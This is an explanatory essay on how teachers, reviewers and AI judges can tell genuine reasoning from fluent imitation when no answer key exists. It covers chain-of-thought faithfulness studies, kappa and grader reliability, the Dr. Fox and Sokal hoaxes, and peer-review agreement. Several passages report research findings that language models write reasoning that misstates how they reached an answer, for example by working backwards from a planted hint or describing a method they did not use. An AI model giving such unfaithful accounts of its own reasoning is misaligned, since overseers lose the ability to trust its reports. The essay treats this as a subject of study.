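# How to tell real reasoning skill from fluent imitation where there is no answer key

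## What does it mean to judge reasoning without an answer key?

Teachers, examiners, editors and courts often have to judge how well someone has reasoned about a question whose right answer nobody can look up, as is the case for most questions in philosophy, history, law and policy. They can't check the conclusion against an answer key, as they could with an arithmetic test, so they need other evidence of whether the reasoning is good.

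Ruth and Daniel have each written an essay arguing that the European powers could have avoided the First World War, even in the last week of July 1914. Both essays are clear and orderly, weigh the alliance system against the choices of individual ministers, and concede something to the other side. Ruth can defend every step of hers. She can say which parts of her argument would survive if Russia had waited another week before mobilising, and which would collapse. Daniel can't do this, because he put together the moves that such essays usually make and doesn't know which of them his conclusion depends on. A reader may find nothing in the essays that shows this difference.

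The marker has no ground truth, meaning an independently established right answer against which to check a judgment, because nobody can rerun 1914. A key that listed only the right conclusion would not help much, because both essays reach the same one and would get the same mark. The marker wants to know whether each writer has genuine reasoning quality, a dependable ability to weigh considerations well that holds up in new cases and under questioning. Daniel's essay is performed reasoning, which is text that has the signs of good reasoning without the ability those signs usually indicate. It does have fluency, the polish, order and confidence of a text as distinct from the soundness of what it says.

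Daniel could also be an AI system. Some researchers worry, for instance, that AI systems can imitate moral reasoning in this way. A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. An AI judge is a language model used to grade the output of people or other models.

### What "genuine" can mean

People who argue about whether some reasoning is genuine often mean different things, one of which is whether the ability holds up in new cases. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for language models) with a team of 29 experts. They treat the questions in any test as a sample from a much larger possible set, so a score matters only as far as it predicts performance on the rest. Their example is a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The setters choose numbers that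 keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict success with awkward ones. A single essay on 1914 is likewise a sample of one, which makes it weak evidence of how well its writer would reason about other questions. They also suggest defining a contested ability partly by what it excludes, as in "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".

"Genuine" can also mean that the stated reasons produced the conclusion. A historian who decided at nineteen that Germany was to blame, and who has collected arguments ever since, may write a sound essay that has little to do with why she believes it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what this would require of a language model's stated reasoning, the steps it writes down as its route to an answer. Each step must be causally relevant, which it isn't if you can replace it with its negation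 and still get the same answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on some outside factor. The account must include every critical cause. They also ask for logical soundness, but less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't show how it reached its answer. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation of 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would lead there. In a broader set of tests with planted answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues concede that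 tests of this kind may overstate the problem.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question about the route by distinguishing "performative" from "genuine" reasoning. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer, and compared them with a second language model that was given only the text written so far. On MMLU-Redux, a test made up mainly of recall questions, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the start, while the written deliberation continued. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved roughly together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the two gained accuracy was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science ones. The contrast was much weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435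 and 0.227. So the same model's written reasoning can be performative on one question and genuine on another. However, the probes work by choosing among four fixed options, which essay questions, such as those in history, don't have.

The remaining meaning is that the reasoner understands. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is and whether behaviour could ever prove it. Most tests of reasoning check whether the ability holds up in new cases, and some, like the planted answers, check whether the stated reasons are the real ones, but none of them settles whether the reasoner understands.

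Whether a model reasons well and whether it accurately explains its reasoning are separate questions. When researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, it reached the correct answer through a mixture of calculation and something like a lookup table. But when asked how it had done this, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. A false explanation like this is important evidence about how far to trust a model's explanations, but it doesn't show that the model will get the next question wrong.

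### What can stand in for the truth

Psychologists have thought about this problem longer than AI researchers have. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) distinguish "gold standards" from "silver standards". The gold standards are coherence, meaning conformity to logic and the laws of probability, and agreement with ground truth. The silver standards, used when those are unavailable, are consistency and discrimination. Adding the opinions of other judges and performance on related questions that have answers gives four common substitutes for an answer key.

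The most familiar method is consensus, which means giving the essays to several historians and seeing what they agree on. This works when the historians are competent, but they can also agree on a poor answer, particularly if they all trained in the same school.

We can check whether someone's beliefs are coherent without consulting other people. Suppose Ruth puts the chance that some diplomatic move could have prevented the war at 30%, and the chance that an early British warning to Germany could have done so at 40%. A British warning is a diplomatic move, so the second chance can't be higher than the first, and her estimates are incoherent whatever the truth about 1914. But beliefs can be consistent with each other and still have nothing to do with the world. Most of the studies that Mellers and colleagues review found only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. Yet in some forecasting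 research, giving more weight to people who did well on coherence tests made the group's combined forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average. Coherence is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but probably too little to certify one person's essay.

Consistency means giving the same judgment to the same case, or to cases alike in every relevant way, and discrimination means giving different judgments to cases that differ. In a study that Mellers and colleagues cite, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure from 45 patient descriptions, five of which appeared twice. Nobody could find out what had happened to the patients, but a doctor's two estimates for the same patient differed by more than 20 percentage points in 13% of cases. At least one estimate in each of those pairs must have been badly wrong. Either property is easy to fake alone. A marker who gives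 every essay a B is perfectly consistent, and one who rolls a die for each essay will give many different grades. Having both is harder, which is why some psychologists combine them in a single index, but a marker who graded purely by length would also have both.

The last substitute is to test people on related questions that someone can check. For example, a historian whose views about 1914 can't be checked against an answer key could forecast the course of a present-day border dispute, and those forecasts can soon be compared with events. This test assumes that skill on the checkable questions carries over to the uncheckable ones.

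### Reliability, validity and kappa

Each of these substitutes is a measurement, and it can lack reliability, validity or both. A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeated or independent measurements give the same result, and valid to the degree that it captures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links poor reliability to random error, which scatters results, and poor validity to systematic error, which pushes them all the same way. If two markers both reward polish, they will agree about Ruth and Daniel. Adding ten more markers with the same taste would make the average steadier without bringing it closer to reasoning quality.

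For reliability between graders the usual statistic is kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders sort 100 essays into sound and unsound, each calls half of them sound, and they agree on 70. If they were tossing coins, they would both say "sound" for about 25 essays and both say "unsound" for about 25, so they would agree on about 50 by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. That is the top of the "fair" band on a widely used scale, which the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* reproduces with a warning that it is only a guide.

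Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score sharply. If each grader had called 80 of the 100 essays sound, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 70 agreements would give a kappa of about 0.06. In an example from the University of York, one observer says "No" to 80 of 100 cases and another says "No" to all of them, so they agree on 80% of the cases but kappa is zero.

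Kappa depends on how common each category is. Suppose two graders are each right nine times in ten and make their mistakes independently. If half the essays are sound, their kappa is 0.64. If only five in a hundred are sound, it drops to about 0.25, although the graders are just as accurate. Comparing kappas from two different sets of essays is therefore risky.

Kappa measures reliability, not validity, however high it is. Validity is much harder to show without ground truth, so researchers usually check a new measure against one that people already accept. AI judges won acceptance this way, because their scores correlated with human grades. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this proves little if the human grades themselves are not valid. They also found that studies comparing AI judges with the same set of human ratings did not use the same definition of "fluency". One gave the judge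 a new definition and another gave it none. Benchmark builders often neglect validity too. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct check. A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the substance of a claim and keep it otherwise. Earlier work had mostly tested whether judges keep their verdicts when the substance stays the same, a test that a judge would pass by always giving the same verdict. Chen and colleagues asked AI judges whether claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only formatting, word order or register. Others made the claim overreach, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a statement about all basins. Three human annotators, who did not know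 which version had been edited, decided which edits changed the substance.

Across seven judges and four subject areas, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. The judges most often missed the deletion of a hedge, which changed the verdict 21% of the time. Testing only the harmless edits would have made these judges look excellent.

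### Why good prose used to be evidence

Markers had good reason to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. Someone who knew the July crisis could write a clear, confident essay about it in a few days. Someone who didn't would have had to learn much of it first, and so would no longer have been ignorant of it when they wrote. The economist Michael Spence worked out the general principle in 1973: a signal is informative when it takes less time, effort or money for people who have the quality in question than for people who lack it. A signal that is equally demanding for everyone doesn't distinguish the two groups.

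Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the gap. Suppose half of a class knows the subject, and that 80% of those who know it turn in a polished essay, against 20% of those who don't. A polished essay then comes from someone who knows the subject 80% of the time. Now give everybody a language model, so that the figures become 95% and 90%. The same polish now points to knowledge about 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. (In a supervised exam with pen and paper, the old inference is as good as it ever was.)

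Something like this has happened in hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Before language models spread, tailoring an application to the job by one standard deviation more raised a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting completion. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

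In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. For those posted since 2023, they checked whether complex prose, meaning long sentences and long words, went with later publication in a peer-reviewed venue. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance among papers that showed such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

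The evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers detected AI use from abstracts alone, and authors who used a language model may already have differed from the rest, so we can't conclude that AI caused the reversal. Complexity is also a crude measure of polish. Finally, the researchers measured quality by peer reviewers' verdicts, so they had to rely on one substitute for truth, consensus, to study how another became less reliable.

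Employers on Freelancer.com, too, began to rely more on applicants' work histories once cover letters became less useful for judging them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the site after an AI tool for writing cover letters arrived there. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers.

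## How easily does fluent imitation pass for good reasoning?

Researchers and hoaxers have repeatedly given evaluators fluent material with little or no sound reasoning, and the evaluators have often accepted it. Most of these tests show less than people assume when they retell them, usually because the evaluators were judging something other than the quality of the reasoning.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

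In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published what is probably the best known of these tests. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to Significance's *PhDs couldn't tell an actor from a renowned scientist*, he took phrases, but not their meaning, from a *Scientific American* article on game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and delivered them with great confidence.

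Dr. Fox lectured to 55 people over three sessions, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, and none of them realised that the lecture was nonsense (Armstrong, 1980). At the session for psychiatrists and psychologists, everyone said he had stimulated their thinking, and 90% thought he had organised his material well. Nine listeners claimed to have read his publications (Kurtz, 2014, *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*).

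But the questionnaire was a poor test of whether he had fooled them. It asked, for example, whether he seemed interested in his subject and whether he put his material across in an interesting way. Someone who had understood nothing could honestly answer yes to both. Some listeners who wrote comments such as "Too intellectual a presentation" may have been politely admitting that they hadn't understood, as a reader suggests in *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the study. Nobody asked the listeners how much they had learned, or tested them on it.

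Ware, one of the original researchers, conceded that last point a year later and ran a better experiment. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. He covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with one lively and one flat version at each level. Each of 207 students watched one version, rated it and took a 26-question test.

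| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, students' ratings did not differ reliably between a lecture with 26 points and one with four, although students scored higher on the test after the fuller lecture. When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest lecture clearly higher than the one with an intermediate number of points. Lively delivery also raised test scores, so the students who liked the lively lectures weren't simply deceived. The liveliness may have helped them learn, or only made them try harder on the test.

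The effect of lively delivery on ratings also depended on whether students had an incentive to learn. Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed data from two such experiments. Among students with an incentive, lively delivery raised only the ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and fuller content raised the ratings of his knowledge. Among students with no incentive, delivery affected every kind of rating more than content did.

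Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students. They tried leaving out the grand introduction, reversing the wording of the questions and warning students about the habit of agreeing with everything. They also showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. The ratings stayed favourable throughout, but when asked whether they had learned anything, almost all the students said no.

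So people can enjoy a lecture and rate it highly while knowing that it taught them nothing. It's reassuring that the students knew this, but their ratings clearly didn't measure what universities use them to measure. The students also may not have recognised the lecture as nonsense, since someone who learns nothing from a lecture may conclude that it was too advanced for them.

### A hoax article and its editors

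In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal, claiming that physical reality is "at bottom a social and linguistic construct". He also traced the axiom of equality in set theory, which states only that two sets with the same members are the same set, to nineteenth-century liberalism. Sokal then revealed in *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies* that the article was a parody. He wanted to test whether a leading journal would print nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' preconceptions. He had written it so that any undergraduate in physics or mathematics would see the joke.

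*Social Text* did not use outside referees, although people sometimes cite the hoax as a failure of peer review. Its editors did not consult a physicist either. Andrew Ross, one of the editors, gave their side in a statement that Windward (1996) forwarded to a mailing list. He wrote that they had found the article "a little hokey" and had asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes. Sokal resisted, and they set the article aside. They later published it in a special issue as a curiosity, an example of how a physicist might approach postmodern philosophy.

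If Ross was right, the editors noticed that the reasoning was weak and printed it for other reasons. But he wrote this after Sokal revealed the hoax, when he had an obvious motive to remember having doubts. His co-editor Bruce Robbins was harder on himself. In a passage quoted in *The Sokal Hoax at 15* (2011), he blamed ignorance of science, absent-mindedness and enthusiasm for a supposed political ally.

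Some readers outside the editorial office also failed to recognize the hoax. In a letter in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), Steve Fuller, a sociologist whose own article had appeared in the same issue as Sokal's, admitted that he hadn't spotted it. He had thought Sokal was ignorant of the history of physics, but still believed the argument was sincere. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel replied that the blunders were elementary. For instance, Sokal had linked the axiom of choice, a statement about picking one member from each of a collection of sets, to being "pro-choice" on abortion.

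Sokal called his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled". He didn't send the journal a parody with the opposite politics, or the same parody under the name of an unknown literary scholar, so we can't tell how much of his success was due to the style, the flattery or his being a physicist. He later complained, in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, that some of his supporters had claimed too much for the experiment.

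### Nonsense made by machine

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues measured the appeal of nonsense more systematically in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015). They took sentences from websites that randomly combine buzzwords into grammatical statements, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their first study, about 280 undergraduates rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and about a quarter of the students gave an average rating of 3 or more. Students who did better on tests of analytic thinking tended to give lower ratings.

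However, these students were rating sentences, not arguments. A generous reader can supply a meaning for a vague sentence, but this is harder to do with an essay whose steps have to follow from one another. In a later study in the same paper, participants rated real motivational quotations as more profound than the random sentences, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the Babel generator to challenge machine graders. The program took up to three keywords and produced a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. A commercial scoring program gave its essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6. The program that the testing organisation ETS used for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, also gave Babel essays high marks.

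Scoring programs of that kind relied on features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, which correlate with good marks when students are honestly trying to answer the question. Perelman's essays had these features but didn't answer the question. They didn't have to persuade a person, whereas on the real GRE a human grader also marked each essay and would probably have noticed the missing answer. His essays are evidence about those programs, which worked quite differently from today's AI judges.

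### Telling a machine from a person

Language models made the imitation much harder to dismiss, because their output was no longer nonsense. In an early test, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023) further trained GPT-3, a model released in 2020, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten questions, took four of the model's answers to each question without selecting for quality, and asked people to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

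The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog got 48%. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, got 24%, which was not reliably better than chance.

Some of the experts' choices had little to do with reasoning. When the question was whether a robot could have beliefs, 11 experts picked one of the machine's answers and only five picked Dennett's. But Dennett's short reply seemed to conflict with his early work, and he later wished he had added a sentence. The experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, partly because some noticed that Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry".

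On average, the experts did rate Dennett's own answers higher than the machine's, 3.73 to 2.34 on a five-point scale of how much each answer resembled something he might say. But each question had four machine answers, so a single good imitation was enough to draw votes away from him. No answer was longer than 146 words, which left little room for an argument, and an answer can sound like Dennett without being as well reasoned as his. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

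*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) is recent, but it tested two old models from the GPT-3.5 family. One of the three authors works at Google DeepMind. Participants read short justifications for choices in moral dilemmas and in situations with no moral stakes, and guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one. With a small bonus for every correct guess, they were right 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the more advanced one, where chance was 50%.

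The more advanced model was easier to spot because its answers were pedantic and repetitive and tended to echo the word "appropriate" from the question. Readers also took length, a lack of typos and the absence of "I" as signs of a machine. When the researchers had a model shorten the weaker model's answers and add typos, people guessed less accurately, though still better than chance.

None of those habits has much to do with the quality of a justification, and length and typos had no detectable effect on whether readers agreed with it. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, readers agreed more often with the machine's justifications than with the human ones. Overall, though, they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

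In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), American adults compared pairs of moral judgments before learning that a machine had written one in each pair. Garcia and colleagues report that participants rated the machine's judgments higher on qualities such as intelligence and morality. Law professors have also sometimes preferred AI answers. Being able to spot a machine's writing is therefore a poor guide to judging its reasoning, since a reader may recognize it by its tidy spelling without knowing whether its argument is good.

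### What a label does

Readers who believe a machine wrote something can make the opposite mistake and mark it down for that reason. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of the styles and asked 556 people which text in each pair fitted the style better.

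Without labels, people chose GPT-4's text 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's text was labeled as human. The labels shifted the choices of thirteen AI judges given the same task by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for the human readers.

However, the label on the human text named Queneau, so some readers may have been deferring to a famous author rather than rejecting a machine. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and found the same bias, but only with AI judges. They were also testing literary style, and a label might have more or less influence on someone marking an argument.

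One of the 30 exercises was to avoid the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Only six of the 33 people who saw that version labelled as human chose it, fewer than chose it when it was correctly labelled. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a label matters less when readers have something definite to check.

### Where expertise helped

Most of these evaluators read or heard the material once, knew little about its subject and had no chance to question the author. The Dr. Fox audiences had half an hour for discussion, but it didn't help them. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes the question time as just as contrived as the lecture, and few listeners would have known enough game theory to ask a question the actor couldn't evade. The editors of *Social Text* also exchanged messages with Sokal, but they asked him to make cuts, not to explain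 his physics.

In the Dennett experiment, philosophy blog readers and Dennett experts were about twice as accurate as ordinary participants. The experts did not detectably outperform the blog readers, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy. This suggests that knowing Dennett's work especially well added little to general training in philosophy, although with only 25 experts, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assume that the experts would have reliably identified the model in a long conversation, but they didn't test this.

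Specialist knowledge lets a reader check particular claims, such as what the axiom of choice states or whether Dennett would deny that animals can suffer. It helps much less when nobody asks the reader to check. The graduate students who had studied game theory still gave Dr. Fox good ratings, on a questionnaire with no question about whether his game theory was right.

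## How far do experts agree about quality, and what does their agreement show?

For more than sixty years, researchers have measured how far experts agree about the quality of written work. Experts agree more often than they would by chance, but two experts often give the same work quite different marks.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

The classic study is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), from the American testing organisation ETS. Fifty-three readers graded 300 papers by first-year college students, using nine grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers did not try to make the readers agree, because they wanted to see how such people grade when left to themselves.

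The 53 readers gave 94% of the papers at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and every paper received at least five. These counts can exaggerate the disagreement, because one eccentric reader is enough to add another grade to a paper's list. The median correlation between pairs of readers, which is more informative, was 0.31, where 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. One reader's grades therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

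More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the personal preferences of individual readers. The rest came from a core of agreement about general merit and from five "schools of thought", groups of readers whose grades were correlated. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the factors behind these schools as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. A paper with a good argument and bad spelling could therefore do well with one school and badly with another. Averaging all the readers' grades would give a steadier result, but it would only partly reflect the quality of the reasoning.

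Examiners who share a marking scheme can do better, depending on the subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, compared ordinary examiners' marks with those of senior examiners, which it treated as "definitive". The examiners marked blind, according to HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* Ofqual reported in *Marking consistency metrics* (2018) that a student's chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. Tes noted that the chance of getting within one grade of it was above 0.95 in every case. But in English the definitive mark is itself one experienced person's opinion, and Ofqual's measure did not allow for a different mark being equally legitimate.

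### Referees and committees

Academic referees are more specialised than the ETS readers, but they don't agree much better. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean reliability was 0.34, meaning that about a third of the variation in ratings reflected differences between manuscripts on which referees agreed. It was 0.23 under a different statistical model, which gives large studies more weight. The mean kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.17. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, so Bornmann and his colleagues consider the high figures in the literature less credible.

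NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). Disagreement was higher among the accepted papers. One committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common, so about half the programme depended on which committee read the papers.

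*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers from 2021, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts, so unanimity within a small panel is weaker evidence than it feels to the panel's members.

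Discussion didn't bring the committees together either. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards. (Some authors put more effort into defending whichever copy of their paper had the better scores, which may have distorted the comparison.)

Discussion raises agreement within a single panel. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied ICLR, another large machine learning conference. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after rebuttal and discussion. The researchers then simulated similar score changes without giving reviewers any new information. Agreement rose to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real rebuttals may correct real mistakes, though we can't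 tell from the scores how often that happened. Still, the simulation shows that reviewers can agree more while choosing worse papers.

Agreement also depends on what the experts are reading. Arbuzov and his co-authors estimate that the correlation between two first-round readings of an ICLR paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 for the 2027 conference. Up to 2025, at least, reviewers' scores for the same paper were no further apart than before. But fewer papers received clearly high ratings, and more were rated near the acceptance line, where an ordinary difference of opinion is enough to change their order. A low correlation can therefore come from papers of similar quality rather than from careless judges.

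### Philosophy, history and policy research

Data on expert agreement in philosophy and history are scarce. In 2011 Lee and Schunn wrote that research on peer review had "notably excluded" philosophy. The nearest substitute comes from grant applications to the Australian Research Council, which the philosopher Carole Lee (2012) cites in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*. The reliability of a single referee was 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in the physical sciences. These figures don't support the idea that the humanities are unusually prone to disagreement, but they pool many subjects and could hide differences between them.

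Editors may agree more closely about the worst submissions. In *How to Read Rejection*, the editors of BJPS, a philosophy of science journal, report "a very high level of agreement" about which papers to reject without sending them to referees. But this is their own account, and they can reject a paper at that stage because it doesn't suit the journal.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of papers, has recent data on agreement about policy research. In *Unjournal data update*, Reinstein (2025) analysed 95 evaluations of 49 papers using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that also works for ratings on a scale. Alpha was 0.52 for overall quality and 0.54 for methods, but only 0.31 for "logic and communication". Evaluators also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the paper's true standing. On logic and communication, another evaluator's best estimate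 fell inside that range only 53% of the time.

These figures are preliminary and the sample is small. The criterion is also a problem because it covers both the correctness of the logical steps and how easy the writing is to follow. Evaluators have to give a clear but unsound paper a single score for both.

### Comparing instead of marking

Some examiners try to get better agreement by giving up marks altogether. In comparative judgment, a grader sees two scripts and says only which is better. Many graders do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. In the version most people use now, each script has an unknown score, and the chance that script A beats script B depends on the difference between their scores, a and b:

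chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A is one unit ahead. A computer finds the scores that make the graders' actual choices most likely, then ranks the scripts by those scores.

Studies of comparative judgment usually report high reliability, often above 0.8. One reason is that a harsh grader and a lenient one can still agree about which of two essays is better. But removing differences in harshness may not improve reliability very much. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, these differences accounted for only about 9% of the variation in reviewers' scores.

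Pooling matters more, because each script's position rests on many people's choices. If the correlation between single graders is r, the reliability of the average of k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The ETS readers gave most papers at least seven different grades, and their grades correlated at 0.31. At that correlation, the average of ten readers' grades would have a reliability of 0.82, and the average of all 53 a reliability of 0.96. A fair test of comparative judgment would therefore compare it with the average of as many ordinary marks as the graders could have produced in the same time.

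Asking people to compare things doesn't by itself make them agree. Reviewers of proposals for ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, have to rank them, and *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order only about 56–57% of the time. Random rankings would agree 50% of the time. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers' scores.

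Researchers also dispute the reliability figure itself. The usual formula is

reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

If the estimated scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.8, the reliability is 0.8. The formula can overstate reliability when software chooses the pairs adaptively, matching scripts with similar estimated scores so that graders don't spend time on obvious choices. Suppose a mediocre script wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs it with other winners. Even if it loses half of those comparisons, its estimated score stays near the top, and few graders compare it with a weak script that might have exposed the mistake. Such luck spreads the estimated scores further apart, and the formula treats the extra spread as real differences between scripts.

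Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, used simulations in 2015 to show that adaptive pairing could produce a high reliability figure even when the simulated graders chose at random. Random pairing largely avoids this problem. A more direct check is to divide the graders into two groups, build a ranking from each group's choices, and see how closely the rankings match. But the rankings would also match if both groups had the same taste in prose.

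### How graders can agree on the wrong thing

A small model shows how far agreement and validity can separate. Suppose every grader scores an essay like this:

score = 0.3 × quality + 0.8 × fluency + noise

Quality and fluency are independent, each with a variance of 1. The noise is independent for each grader and has a variance of 0.27. Quality contributes 0.09 to the variance of a score, fluency 0.64 and noise 0.27, for a total of 1. Two graders share the quality and fluency parts, so their scores correlate at 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73, far above any correlation found among the ETS readers or the journal referees. Yet each grader's scores correlate with quality at only 0.30.

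Adding graders hardly helps. The average of n graders correlates with quality at 0.3 / √(0.73 + 0.27/n), which is 0.32 for two graders and 0.34 for ten. The correlation can never exceed 0.3 / √0.73, or about 0.35, because averaging removes only the noise. By the pooling formula, the ten graders' average has a reliability of 0.96, even though it correlates with quality at only 0.34.

Now suppose that an editor rewrites all the essays to the same level of polish without changing their arguments. Fluency no longer varies, so the graders' agreement can come only from quality. The correlation between two graders falls from 0.73 to 0.25, while each grader's correlation with quality rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The average of ten graders' scores correlates with quality at 0.88. Anyone who judged the panel by its agreement would wrongly conclude that the editing had made its scores less accurate.

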